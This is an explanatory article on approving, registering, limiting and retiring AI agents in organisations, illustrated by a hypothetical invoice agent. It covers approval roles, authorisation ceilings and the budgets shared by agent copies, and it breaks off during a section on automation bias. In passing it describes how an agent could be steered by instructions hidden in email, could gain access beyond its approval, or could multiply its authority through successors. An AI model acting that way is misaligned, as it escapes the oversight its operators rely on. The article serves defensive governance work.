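# Approving, registering and removing AI agents in organisations

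## What does it mean to add an AI agent to an organisation, or to remove one?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions on other systems. For example, an agent might read a supplier's message, look up the order, book the invoice and send a reply, whereas a chatbot that only drafts the reply is not an agent in this sense. Organisations use agents for customer service, software development, security work and office administration, and identity vendors such as Microsoft and Okta now sell systems that give each agent its own account.

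Adding an agent to an organisation involves registering it as well as starting the program. Registration means entering the agent in a registry, a list of the organisation's agents with their owners, permissions and status. The entry names an owner, who runs and maintains the agent technically, and a sponsor, who is accountable for why the agent exists and whether it should continue. Microsoft's *Key concepts*, part of its Entra identity service documentation, makes the same division and gives sponsors no technical access. The agent then receives permissions and begins to work with counterparts, which may be tools, people, other agents or outside organisations. Removing the agent means undoing all of this, including the parts held in other people's systems.

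If nobody takes these steps, the agent often works through an employee's account. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as common for people to hand their own passwords and keys to agents. The logs then record the agent's actions under the employee's name, and the organisation cannot block the agent without also blocking the employee.

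A hypothetical manufacturing company wants an agent to handle the invoices sent to its accounts department. This invoice agent reads the mailbox suppliers write to and enters the invoices in the accounting system. To extract figures from scanned pages, it calls a document-reading agent that the accounts and purchasing departments share. When an amount does not match the order, the invoice agent exchanges messages with an agent that the supplier runs.

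### How an agent differs from an application and from an employee

Organisations have given accounts to programs for decades. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional service account as one that runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance. An agent turns a goal into a series of calls, picks its tools while it runs, uses the results in choosing its next step, and may pass subtasks to other agents. Knowing which program uses an account is therefore little help in predicting what the account will do. What the agent can do also depends on which tools are available to it on a given day.

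Agents also differ from ordinary software in how they receive instructions. Ordinary software takes them from button clicks and forms, which leave a clear record of what the user wanted. Agents interpret free text, images and forwarded mail, as South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login. A sentence in a supplier's email can therefore change what the invoice agent does next, whereas a conventional import program would only store the sentence.

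According to Microsoft's *What are agent identities*, administrators expect an application's account to be stable for years and to have a known owner, but an agent may exist for only a few minutes, and an automated workflow may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day.

The comparison with hiring a person fits the paperwork best. Microsoft's documentation uses the term "hiring manager" for an agent's user account, and South treats an agent that leaves a company as a non-human employee who needs a proper off-boarding. But an agent doesn't have a password or passkey as a human user does. For older systems that accept only human users, Microsoft pairs the agent's identity one-to-one with a special user account. An agent also cannot be held accountable for its conduct, so its sponsor must be.

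When an employee resigns, the personnel system records an end date, which can trigger the closing of her accounts. An agent has no end date unless someone sets one. If its sponsor leaves the role and nobody takes over, it becomes an orphaned agent, which still has access but has no one responsible for it.

### Identity, credentials and gateways

NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines defines a digital identity as a set of attributes that uniquely describes a subject within a given context. For an agent, these attributes are an identifier and facts such as its owner and purpose, which together distinguish it from every other agent in the organisation's systems. The guidelines restrict "subject" to natural persons, so applying the definition to software extends it beyond its stated scope.

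No settled standard for agents has replaced the older vocabulary. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, were still asking industry which facts an agent's identity should contain and whether it should be permanent or last only for one task. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, now offers a summary of the replies and invites further comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence). A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, which is still a draft.

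An agent's identity can outlast any one run of its program. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, separates the lasting identity from the running instance, so that an agent can restart or move to another machine without losing its authority or breaking its audit trail. At the end of the month, the company might run ten copies of the invoice agent under one identity. Stopping one copy would not remove the agent from the organisation.

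A credential is anything an agent presents to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a key, a certificate or a token. An access token is a usually short-lived credential that lets its holder use a particular service within stated limits. Tokens commonly come from an identity provider, the central service that holds accounts and confirms them to other systems. An identity is separate from its credentials. In Microsoft's *Agent identities*, for example, the identity has no credentials of its own, and a separate object, the agent identity blueprint, obtains tokens for it.

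Delegation means that a person or agent gives some of their authority to another agent. South contrasts it with impersonation, in which the agent appears to be the user. Under proper delegation, the token contains the names of both the person who gave the authority and the agent that uses it. An agent may also have rights of its own. The invoice agent might write to the accounting system using its own rights, answer a manager's query using the manager's rights, and give the document-reading agent permission to open one scanned file.

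A gateway is a checkpoint between an agent and a tool that allows or refuses each call. South recommends separating the component that intercepts calls from the service that decides whether to allow them, so that security staff can set the rules in one place. A gateway can also exchange a modern token for the simple key that an older system requires. If the company's accounting system is one of these older systems, it receives the same key whichever agent is calling, so only the gateway can distinguish the invoice agent from the others.

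### Three decisions behind one approval

A request to "approve the invoice agent" contains three decisions, and they can have different answers.

Part of adding an AI agent to an organisation is deciding whether it may exist there at all. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a governance scheme for machine identities in which organisations make this decision before deployment. The scheme calls for a documented business reason, a named human owner, a statement of the least access the agent needs, a security review and an entry in the registry. In practice, this step can be almost automatic. When someone builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little programming, the agent automatically gets an identity, and Microsoft records the builder as its sponsor. A registry entry therefore doesn't prove that anyone considered whether the agent should be there.

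The organisation must decide separately, for each resource, whether the agent may use it. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which establishes whether the caller may do what it requests. The invoice agent can prove its identity and still have no right to release a payment, and permission to read the suppliers' mailbox does not include permission to send from it.

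These permissions can grow without anyone deciding that they should. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that someone approved to read a calendar but that later gains access to email, files or payments. The agent can then do far more than the approver intended, even though nobody has installed new code. They want every new tool, every change in a tool's description and every delegation to a sub-agent to trigger a new approval or a narrowing of the agent's scope.

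The remaining decision is whether the agent may deal with a given counterpart. For a tool inside the company, this is usually the same as the decision about the resource. The two decisions differ when somebody else runs the counterpart. Unlike a data store that the company can lock, the supplier's agent sends its own requests and acts on the messages it receives, under rules that the supplier sets. The supplier must also decide whether to accept messages from the invoice agent. Even inside the company, the purchasing department helps decide who may use the document-reading agent it shares.

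Existing standards give the least help with deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar agent or service. South describes an agent that searches a public catalogue of tools and finds a service that is new to both the agent and its user, so the user has no grounds for trusting it. South proposes letting the agent pause and ask its user for explicit approval on a trusted device before any data moves. Between companies, a service may trust the platform an agent runs on but be unable to identify the person the agent is acting for. Surapani and colleagues list this among the unresolved problems. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase of NIST's project.

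Approving, registering and removing an agent are all decisions about standing arrangements. Approving a single action is a separate decision, such as whether the invoice agent may book a particular invoice for a particular amount now. Surapani and colleagues argue that systems should authorise each call when it is made, rather than rely on broad trust given at the start. In their account, the model only proposes an action, and something outside the model has to permit it. This is practical as long as a gateway applies the rules automatically.

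Requiring human-in-the-loop approval for every call an agent makes, so that a named person must agree before each one proceeds, is impracticable. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to shift an advertising budget towards whatever draws the most clicks, an instruction that can become hundreds of calls within seconds. NIST compares the likely result to a known attack in which criminals send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. Approving single actions is therefore a poor substitute for deciding whether the agent belongs in the organisation. Once an agent is admitted, the organisation can still refuse a particular action, such as booking an unusual invoice, even if the agent is in good standing.

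### Four states, and three ways to stop an agent

Surapani and colleagues propose that a registry distinguish four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. A registered agent has an entry but has not started work. An active agent may obtain credentials and use them. A suspended agent has stopped temporarily, while a retired agent has stopped permanently and only its record remains.

Registering an agent and activating it are separate steps, though many people take an entry in the registry for permission to start. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) reports a trial on Amazon's AgentCore platform in which the experimenters registered six agents as drafts, which other systems could not discover and which handled no requests. They then gave each agent five prompts and scored the answers for correctness and helpfulness. An agent could go forward for approval and publication only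 after passing this test. All six passed, and the lowest correctness score was 0.8 out of 1. Five prompts are a thin test, but the trial is a useful example of registering agents first and deciding separately, later, whether to let them work.

An organisation can stop an agent in three ways. Suspension halts the agent reversibly and leaves its identity and records in place. Revocation withdraws a credential, a permission or a delegation. It can be narrow; for example, the company might revoke the invoice agent's right to message one supplier and leave everything else running. Deprovisioning, the only one of the three meant to be permanent, removes the agent's identity and all its permissions.

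People often say they have "revoked an agent" when they have revoked only a credential, and the agent can then regain access. Suppose the company's security staff revoke the token the invoice agent uses to access the accounting system, but do nothing else. The agent's next call fails, so it requests a new token, as such programs routinely do when an old one expires. Its account is still active, so the identity provider issues a new token and the bookings resume.

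Withdrawing the agent's keys as well closes that route but leaves others open. The invoice agent is still on the supplier's list of accepted senders and on the document-reading agent's list of permitted callers. Anyone who attaches a new key to the old identity regains those relationships, whether they are an intruder or a colleague repairing what looks like a fault. South therefore calls a compromised identity that stays registered a dormant but persistent threat, and wants the organisation to delete the identity at the identity provider and notify every connected system of the deletion. Propagation, the spread of a revocation from where it was decided to every place that must enforce it, is a separate problem.

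South writes of irrevocably purging the agent and its entitlements. But Surapani and colleagues want retirement to preserve the audit records, and *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires an agent's termination to leave behind its final state and evidence. An organisation can do both by deleting everything that still functions and keeping whatever documents the agent's past, including its identifier. NIST defines an identifier as never being reassigned to another entity in the same context. This rule is useful in practice because, if the company gave the invoice agent's identifier to its successor, any forgotten entry on an access list would let the successor in.

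In the constructed example, the invoice agent's path from request to retirement runs as follows:

1. The head of accounts requests the agent, states its purpose and becomes its sponsor. An engineer becomes its owner.
2. The company allows the agent to exist and enters it in the registry. It is registered and has no credentials yet.
3. The company allows it to read the mailbox and write to the accounting system. It decides separately about the document-reading agent and the supplier's agent, and the supplier agrees on its side.
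4. The identity provider issues the first tokens, and the agent becomes active.
5. The agent books a batch of invoices twice. The owner suspends it, corrects the fault and reactivates it.
6. The company drops the supplier and revokes the agent's permission to exchange messages with that supplier's agent. The invoice agent stays active for its other work.
7. The company replaces its accounting system and no longer needs the agent. It deprovisions the identity, informs the remaining counterparts and marks the registry entry as retired.

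## Who may approve a new agent?

Particular people in a company decide whether an agent such as the invoice agent may exist and what it may use, and none of them knows enough to make all these decisions alone. The head of accounts understands invoices but may not know what else the agent could reach through the accounting system. The security staff may know that but not whether the accounts department needs the agent.

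### What each person can judge

The person who requests an agent usually knows the work best. The head of accounts, for example, can say which invoices take the most time and what a wrong booking would cost her department. She is less able to judge the risk to other people, such as suppliers whose bank details pass through the mailbox. Often the requester has also built the agent, so the approvers depend on her own description of it. Microsoft calls this person the maker, while *Concepts and terminology* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses the word publisher. In its launch post for Agent Registry, its catalogue of agents and tools, AWS concedes that approvers today see only what the publisher provides.

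The owner can judge whether the agent works reliably, which credentials it needs and how to stop it. In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Microsoft's identity service that manages agents' accounts, owners can change how an agent authenticates, manage its credentials and appoint other owners and sponsors. This technical role doesn't equip an engineer to decide whether the accounts department should hand its bookings to an agent. Microsoft also makes owners optional and lets a program be an owner, so that another service can manage agents without human involvement. A company that wants the owner's opinion before it admits an agent must therefore make sure the agent has an owner who is a person.

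Microsoft requires a sponsor for each agent identity. The sponsor can judge the business reason for the agent but, without technical access, may be unable to tell what its permissions allow. A sponsor can also be a group, and every member then has the sponsor's rights. This keeps the role filled when somebody changes jobs, but if the whole accounts department sponsors the invoice agent, no one person is accountable for it.

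A platform administrator runs the system on which people publish or register agents. In the Microsoft 365 admin centre, where companies manage their Microsoft office software, only an AI Administrator or a Global Administrator can approve requests. These administrators see agents from every department, so they can notice when two teams have built the same agent or when an agent requests unusually broad permissions, but they rarely know how sensitive the data in a particular ledger is.

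A security reviewer considers how somebody could misuse the agent, for instance by hiding an instruction in a supplier's email. She needs more than a short description to do this. Reltio, which sells data-management software, shows the approver an agent's system prompt (the standing instructions for the language model), the tools it may use and the results of an automatic scan. The approver can also run the agent before deciding. A reviewer can estimate the danger from this material, but she has no special knowledge of whether saving clerks' time justifies the risk.

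The person in charge of the accounting system knows which records are confidential, which entries are hard to undo and who else depends on the figures, but she sees only her own system. Permission to read outside email and permission to book invoices may each look acceptable to the person who grants it, but an agent with both can turn a stranger's message into an entry in the books. Somebody therefore has to look at all the permissions together, and the security reviewer is best placed to do this. Workplace law may also require the company to consult its employees before approving an agent.

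### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that no single person can complete a sensitive process alone. Accounts departments apply it to payments, where the clerk who adds a supplier does not also release money to that supplier. For agents, it means that the person who requests an agent cannot be its only approver.

Having someone other than the requester approve an agent can guard against three problems. The requester and her department benefit from the agent, while others bear part of the risk. She may also be mistaken about what the agent can access, and a second person could notice. Finally, someone may have stolen her account. Microsoft's *Configure Agent Publishing and Deployment Controls*, a page of deployment advice, describes how an attacker who controls a developer's account could publish an agent that copies out company data. If approval were compulsory, an administrator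 could stop the agent from being published. Microsoft presents this attack as a possibility and cites no case in which it happened.

Software can enforce part of the separation. AWS has separate permissions for submitting a record to its registry and for changing the record's status, so a company can let builders submit records without letting them approve any. Such limits often don't apply to administrators. An AWS registry administrator can create, change and approve records, and AWS notes that the administrator is often also the curator, its name for the approver. An administrator who builds an agent can therefore approve it without anyone else reviewing it, unless the company has its own rule against this.

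Default settings can also merge roles that a company meant to keep separate. In Agent ID, as in Copilot Studio, Microsoft by default makes the person who creates an agent its sponsor. It exempts people who hold its agent-administration roles, so that they do not become responsible for every agent they create. If a company counts the sponsor's agreement as its approval, this default lets requesters approve their own agents. The company can avoid this by naming someone else as sponsor at the start.

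If the approver reads only the requester's description of the agent, neither of them will catch a mistake in it, so requiring two people does not guarantee two independent judgements.

### Approval to appear in a catalogue

On some platforms, approving an agent only adds it to a catalogue that staff can search, so an unapproved agent can still run.

In Microsoft 365, for example, someone who has built an agent with Agent Builder, a simple tool inside the Copilot assistant, can pass it on in two ways. She can share a link with named people, groups or teams, and Microsoft applies no review to this. She can also submit the agent to the organisation's catalogue, where it waits until an administrator publishes it in the Agent Store. Even if that never happens, she and everyone she has shared the agent with can keep using it unless an administrator blocks it. However, Microsoft says that blocking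 an agent built in SharePoint or Foundry, two of its other building tools, affects only its availability in Copilot Chat.

Agents can be shared widely without review. In October 2025, when Microsoft introduced a way to limit sharing, Topedia's *Admins can now restrict who can share Copilot Studio Lite agents* (2025) reported that the default let every user of the tool share agents with the entire organisation. The strictest setting, "No users", still lets people share directly with specific individuals, and Microsoft applies the setting only to agents from Agent Builder.

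Submissions to the catalogue go into a list of requests in the admin centre. For a new agent, Microsoft shows the administrator its description, owner, data sources and the actions it can carry out. The administrator then rejects the agent or approves it by choosing who may install it, applying a template of security policies and consenting to the permissions it requests. In spring 2025, an AI Administrator could publish an agent but could not give this consent, according to Microsoft's *AI Admin role has permissions to manage Copilot agents* (2025). Publishing an agent and granting its permissions could therefore require two people at that time.

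The same list contains requests for updates and activations. When a maker changes a published agent, the approved version stays in the store until an administrator accepts the new one, but people who received the agent through sharing get the change immediately. An activation request comes from someone who wants to create her own instances of an agent, which are working copies made from a template. A refusal prevents her from creating any instances, rather than just keeping the agent out of a catalogue. According to Microsoft, if the administrator approves the request, the new agent appears in the organisation chart under its creator.

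All of this depends on an administrator checking the list. Topedia's *From Agent Builder to the Agent Store* (2026) reports that neither AI administrators nor global administrators are notified when a user submits an agent, and recommends a separate channel such as a service-management tool. In summer 2026 Microsoft announced that it would clear out pending requests from before 1 June, and gave administrators until 20 August to decide on any they wanted to keep. The clear-out suggests that some requests had gone unanswered for more than eleven weeks.

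Microsoft's documentation is also unclear about whether agents need approval by default. According to its guide to agent requests, an administrator must approve an agent before it becomes available across the organisation. But according to its deployment advice, a company has to configure approval for publishing, activation and updates, and agents can otherwise reach users without oversight. An administrator can check this in her own company by submitting a harmless agent and seeing whether it appears in the store before anyone approves it.

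In AWS Agent Registry, a curator approves or rejects the record of each new agent. AWS (2026) released a preview in April, and the registry became generally available on 31 August. A publisher writes a draft record describing the agent and submits it. The registry then sends a signal that can start the company's own checks, and the record waits for the curator's decision. Only approved records appear in searches. If the publisher edits an approved record, it becomes a draft again and needs a new approval.

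By default, AWS requires a person to review each record. The only automatic rule it supports is to approve every submission. AWS supplies the connections for an approval procedure, but each company has to build the procedure itself. AWS recommends that it include at least a search for duplicates, a security scan and approval by a person.

An agent can be running before anyone has reviewed its record. One of the registry's newer features finds agents already running on AWS's AgentCore platform, anywhere in the company's accounts, and can enter them in the registry as drafts. This makes "shadow agents", meaning agents that run without oversight, visible, although AWS claims that the feature avoids them. For now it covers only agents on AgentCore. AWS plans to enforce the registry's decisions when somebody calls an agent, but doesn't do so yet. Approval also doesn't give anyone access to the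 agent, since a developer who finds it in the catalogue must still obtain credentials through the company's own procedure.

The launch post also quotes satisfied customers, including the chief information officer of Southwest Airlines, who credits the registry with significantly reducing duplicated development work. She gives no figures, and an endorsement in a seller's own announcement is weak evidence that curators reject unsuitable agents.

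### Approval that holds back access or deployment

Microsoft Entra Agent ID places approval at a different point. To create an agent's identity, a person must hold a suitable administrative role or own the blueprint that serves as the identity's template. Microsoft requires a sponsor at this stage but describes no approval by a second person. Once created, the identity can have very little access.

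Approval comes in when the agent needs more permissions. An administrator assembles an access package, which is a bundle of permissions with rules about who may request it, who must approve the request and when the access expires. Microsoft allows up to three stages of approval, so the manufacturing company could send a request first to the finance director and then to the person in charge of the relevant system. The sponsor, or the agent itself while it is working, can make the request, and the agent does not receive the permissions until an approver accepts it. An administrator can also assign the package directly. Before the access expires, the sponsor gets a notice and may request an extension, which can require another approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends.

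This is a real block, but only on the permissions in the package. Microsoft does not allow packages for agents to include roles inside applications, in SAP's business software or on SharePoint sites. If the manufacturing company keeps its books in SAP, it will need another procedure for the invoice agent's most sensitive permission.

A registry can also stop an agent from starting. Solo Enterprise for agentregistry, a commercial product from the software company Solo.io, has an optional approval mode, described in its documentation under *Artifact approval*. Once an administrator switches it on, other users need an administrator's approval to add, change or delete an entry. New entries stay out of the catalogue until they are approved. A builder can ask the registry to deploy an agent before then, but the deployment goes ahead only once an administrator approves the entry. If the administrator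 rejects the entry, the deployment stays pending until the builder deletes it or changes it to use an approved agent.

This is the strictest of these arrangements, though it has gaps. Administrators can add their own agents without approval. The approval requirement covers only deployments made through the registry, so somebody can still start the same program on another machine. Deletions also need approval, so a builder who finds a fault in her agent cannot remove its entry from the catalogue herself.

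### Matching the approval to the risk

Requiring every possible approver to review every agent would be slow, and staff could easily avoid the wait by letting an agent work through their own accounts. Many organisations will therefore want a short procedure for agents that can do little harm and a longer one for the rest.

Public guidance on approving agents is so far clearer on principles than on details. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the government published in January 2026, recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment and make people meaningfully accountable for it. NIST's project on agent identity is unfinished and has not yet produced a list of approvers for American companies.

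*Sponsor Cheat Sheet*, part of a community-written framework for US financial firms, sets out a fast path in more detail. The maker of a personal agent answers six yes-or-no questions. To qualify, the agent must not take financial actions, handle confidential market or personal information, deal with outside customers or reach data the maker cannot already see. If all six answers are "no", the maker's line manager receives a message with buttons to approve or decline.

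The manager's review is expected to take about two minutes. She checks that she supervises the employee making the request, that the agent's purpose fits his job, that it is for personal use and that his answers are believable. Automatic checks are supposed to cover technical safety, so she does not vouch for it. But she becomes the accountable supervisor on the firm's record for seven years, which is a long commitment for such a short review. If she does not reply, the system reminds her on day four, passes the request to her own manager on day seven and refuses it on day eleven.

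The weak point of this design is that the maker classifies his own agent. He and his manager may both fail to realise, for example, that one of its tools can send messages outside the firm. The framework is also only a template and offers no evidence that managers catch wrong answers. *Control 2.26*, a companion page, limits the damage from a bad decision by giving many agents' access an expiry date. After that, a person has to renew the access and document a business reason.

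Some platforms cannot run two procedures side by side. AWS's automatic rule approves everything in a registry, so a company that uses AWS would need a separate registry for low-risk agents or its own procedure for identifying and approving them.

The invoice agent fails the fast path at the first question about financial actions because it writes to the accounting system. A reduced version could pass. Suppose the head of accounts first wants an agent, for her use only, that reads a list of invoice numbers and due dates and flags invoices that are nearly overdue. She can already see the list, and the agent cannot send messages or change records. Her line manager, the finance director, confirms that this fits her job and approves it the same day. If she later wants the agent to book invoices, she should submit a new request, because the approval covers only reading the list and flagging invoices.

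The full invoice agent takes the longer path. The head of accounts is both requester and sponsor here, so the company needs other people to approve it:

| Approver | Question | Decision on the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Is the agent worth having, and who deals with its mistakes? | Yes, if a clerk checks all invoices that do not match an order |
| Security reviewer | What could an outsider make the agent do? | Yes to the mailbox, after a test with instructions hidden in an invoice; not yet to the supplier's agent |
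| Head of the accounting system | Which records may the agent change? | It may create invoice entries, but may not release payments or change bank details |
| Purchasing department | May the agent use the shared document-reading agent? | Yes, for scanned invoices only |
| Platform administrator | Are the other approvals in place, and who may use the agent? | Yes, for the accounts department only |

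The engineer who will own the agent gives the approvers evidence, for example on how to stop it, but does not approve his own work. The security reviewer has refused only the connection to the supplier's agent, so the company can admit the agent without it. A clerk can write to the supplier about mismatched invoices until the reviewer is satisfied.

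## What does an approval cover, and do human reviewers catch problems?

When approvers agree to an invoice agent, they are approving a particular model, a set of instructions and a short list of tools. Unless somebody writes these details down, nobody can tell six months later whether the agent in the accounts department is still the one they approved. Reviewers also need the details to decide whether to approve the agent in the first place.

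### What the registration record should contain

There is no settled standard for such a record. The nine items below would give the company's approvers enough information for their decisions.

| Item | Entry for the invoice agent | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Book supplier invoices that match an order; pass all others to a clerk | Whether the agent needs each permission |
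| Responsible people | Sponsor: head of accounts. Owner: a named engineer | Who answers for the agent and who can stop it |
| Model and version | One named model, fixed at the version the engineer tested | Whether the test results still apply |
| Instructions | Full text of the system prompt, version 7 | What the agent should do with unusual invoices |
| Tools | Mailbox (read only); accounting system (create invoice entries only); document-reading agent (scanned invoices only) | What the agent could do with all the tools together |
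| Data | Invoices, orders, and the bank details that appear on invoices | Whose information passes through the agent |
| Memory | Numbers of booked invoices, for 12 months; no text from emails | Whether one message can affect later work |
| Right to create sub-agents | None; up to ten copies of itself at the end of the month | How many programs can work under one approval |
| Expiry date | 12 months after approval | When somebody must look again |

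The approval record should cover the agent's memory, which is easy to leave out. If the agent saves text from a supplier's email, an instruction hidden in that text can influence how the agent treats other invoices weeks later, even after a clerk has deleted the email. The record should also include the model's version. South wants an agent's identity to include its model, version and capabilities so that a service can consider the risk before granting access.

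Existing products and proposals record only some of this. HashiCorp's *Agent registry* describes the records in Vault, the company's software for storing keys and controlling who may use them. Each record links an agent to one identity and lists the policies that limit the agent. The fields for the agent's owner and purpose are optional, and there are none for its model, tools or expiry date, so a company using Vault would have to keep those details elsewhere.

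Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, identify an agent version much more precisely. Their prototype requires eight fields, including digests of the agent's code, model settings, skills and memory rules. A digest is a short string computed from content, and it changes whenever the content does, so software can detect that the invoice agent's memory rules have changed since approval. But a reviewer can't tell from a digest what the agent is for or whether the change is harmless, so she also needs the readable record.

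### Why self-registration leaves nobody accountable

Some services let programs register themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools, adopted a method for this called dynamic client registration. A program sends its details to a public address, and the service returns an identifier and credentials. This makes it easy for many agents to connect to many services they have never used before.

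Nobody has to log in or prove which company they work for to register a client, so the service has no link from the new identifier to a developer, an organisation or anyone else who could answer for it. South calls this a critical security flaw. An attacker can also overload the service by registering huge numbers of clients. If an agent misbehaves, the service can block its identifier, but the same program can register again under another one.

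In one proposed alternative, the client publishes a description of itself at a secure web address, and the service fetches and checks that description. The service can then at least identify who controls the address, which is some evidence of who runs the agent. It doesn't show that anyone there reviewed the agent or is responsible for it. A company that wants a sponsor for every agent has to require one before it issues credentials.

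### The authorisation ceiling

An approval should also limit what the agent can do with other people's permissions. Vault does this with an authorisation ceiling. When an agent acts on someone's behalf, Vault checks the request against that person's ordinary policies and, separately, against the agent's ceiling, and allows the request only if both permit it.

Suppose the head of accounts asks the invoice agent to sort out a disputed invoice, and Vault holds a separate key for each operation. The two sets are:

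- P, the head of accounts: {read invoices, create invoice entries, release payments}
- C, the agent's ceiling: {read invoices, create invoice entries, read the purchasing department's orders}
- P ∩ C: {read invoices, create invoice entries}

The agent cannot release a payment for her, although she could release it herself, because the ceiling does not include payments. It also cannot show her the purchasing department's orders, because she has no right to see them. The ceiling never adds to an employee's access, so she cannot use the agent to get around her own restrictions. Approvers can also set the ceiling once, without knowing who will use the agent.

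By default, Vault lets the agent read its own record but stops it from using a person's permissions to change that record. Otherwise, an administrator who used the agent might unintentionally let it raise its own ceiling. An administrator can turn this default off.

However, the ceiling has a large gap, because HashiCorp applies it only when an agent acts for someone else. When the invoice agent books matching invoices overnight on its own behalf, only the ordinary policies attached to its identity limit it. The approvers therefore need to check those policies as well. They also need another way to catch wrong entries, since permission to create entries covers wrong ones too.

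### How an agent outgrows its approval

Even if the ceiling stays the same, the agent can change, most obviously when it gets a new tool. If an engineer gives the invoice agent a tool for sending email, the agent can pass bank details to outsiders, which it could not do when the security reviewer tested it. Adding a tool should always require new approval.

A changed tool description is harder to notice. Agents read these descriptions to decide which tool to use. Suppose the purchasing department changes the description of its document-reading agent from "reads scanned invoices" to "reads any attachment". The invoice agent may start sending it contracts, even though nobody has changed the invoice agent's code or list of tools. The company can keep a copy of the approved description and have software compare it with the current one. A spelling correction can go through without review, but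 a change to what the tool does or when agents should use it needs a reviewer.

A new model can respond differently to the same instructions. The engineer should at least repeat the original tests, including the security reviewer's test with instructions hidden in an invoice. If the results differ, the approvers need to decide again. They should also decide again if the new model comes from another provider, because that provider would then receive the company's invoices.

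According to Surapani and colleagues, sub-agents may have hidden prompts, separate memories and their own credentials, so a reviewer who has examined only the main agent may have missed much of the system. The invoice agent has no right to create sub-agents, and giving it that right would need fresh approval. For an agent that does have the right, the approvers could approve in advance a particular kind of sub-agent with fixed permissions, and require another decision for anything beyond that.

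South wants permissions to become narrower each time one agent hands work to another. The agent can ask a central server for a more limited token at each step, which is easier to control but takes time. Or it can use tokens that the holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. Such tokens suit agents that work across many systems, but there is no settled way to revoke them once agents have passed them on.

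### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

Copying an agent can multiply its authority even if every copy is harmless on its own. In their October 2026 proposal, Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that may spend at most 100 units. It produces two modified successors, and each passes inspection because it stays within the limits set for the original. If both inherit the full 100-unit allowance, together they can spend 200 units.

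Their solution is to keep a ledger outside the agents' control and make successors share whatever is left. If the original agent had a budget of B and has spent d, the budgets of its successors must satisfy

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B − d.

If the agent has spent 30 of its 100 units, it can pass on 70. Its two successors could receive 40 and 30, but not 70 each. The original loses its authority at the moment the successors gain theirs.

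The same ledger also covers replacing one version of an agent with another. If the system crashes after an engineer starts a new version of the invoice agent but before the old one has been stopped, both might book the same invoices. Zhu and Wang avoid this by making the two changes a single step, so the ledger records either both or neither.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version, usually because the new one has a fault. Zhu and Wang treat the restored version as a new member of the family, with a new sequence number and a new authorisation decision, even if its code is identical. In their scheme, rollback does not undo the agent's past spending or bring old approvals back into force. Requiring a new decision would be useful for the invoice agent, which once booked a batch of invoices twice. The version from before the repair had a valid approval at the time, but restoring it would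 also restore the fault.

Splitting an agent can cause problems with permissions as well as budgets. One successor might keep the right to read confidential data while another keeps the right to send messages outside the company. Together they could leak data, which nobody approved either of them to do. Zhu and Wang want the ledger to check complete actions, including the data involved and its destination, rather than each permission separately. They also require the evidence for a new version to come from somebody the proposer does not control, so an agent cannot use a second account to approve its own successor.

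Zhu and Wang prove that their rules hold under several assumptions. The most demanding is that every protected action passes through a checkpoint that consults the ledger. They also ran 32 test decisions through each of two implementations and got the expected answer all 64 times. But they chose the cases themselves, and the prototype does not verify who is calling it. The tests therefore support the consistency of the design but provide little evidence of how it would work in a company. The prototype does not allow two active successors to hold the same permission, so the company could not use it to split the invoice agent into two agents that both book invoices.

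The company can use this system's main idea without adopting the whole system. It can approve a maximum number of copies and a shared limit on their bookings, then let the engineer start and stop copies within those limits. The engineer would need fresh approval to exceed either limit, or to roll back to an earlier version that the approvers haven't already listed as safe to restore.

### How well people review access rights

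These reapprovals would achieve little if reviewers accepted whatever they saw. Companies have some experience of reapproval from periodic access reviews, in which managers confirm or revoke existing permissions. At the University of Utah, for example, managers do this every four months for staff with elevated access to certain applications. The university's process currently covers only employees, so it would miss an agent's permissions.

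In interviews for *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014), people described these reviews as difficult because of their scale, technical complexity and frequency, as well as human errors and exceptional cases. The researchers then designed an interface that shows information about employees' jobs and past access next to their current rights. In a comparison with two commercial systems, 340 participants worked more efficiently with the new interface in five of seven tasks, but they were more accurate in only one task and less accurate in another.

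Reviewers in real companies may revoke very few access rights. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study in which reviewers revoked only 1.2% of the rights they reviewed. Baumer and colleagues also asked ten experts what percentage of access rights in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8%. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the experts were not estimating the figure for the organisation in the case study, whose employees may have had unusually few unnecessary rights.

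Baumer and colleagues ran their own experiment, in which the correct decisions were known. They gave 102 students the role of a manager in a fictional marketing department. Each student reviewed 160 access rights, half of which were excessive, using a one-page description of what each team did. On average, 21.6% of the rights that the students kept were excessive. This means they missed about 19 of the 80 excessive rights and caught roughly three quarters. They also removed about 9 of the 80 rights that employees needed.

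The students did much better than the case study would suggest, probably because their task was easier. They had a clear description of every team's work and only one department to review. They may also have been more suspicious because so many of the rights were wrong. A manager who has approved dozens of harmless agents may check the next one less carefully. Still, the experiment is a good reason to give approvers a complete registration record, since people can find unnecessary permissions when they know what the work requires.

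### Automation bias

Reviewers may also accept a computer's suggestion too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Baumer and colleagues tested something close to this by dividing the students into three groups. The software preselected "accept" for every right in the first group, "reject" in the second, and nothing in the third.

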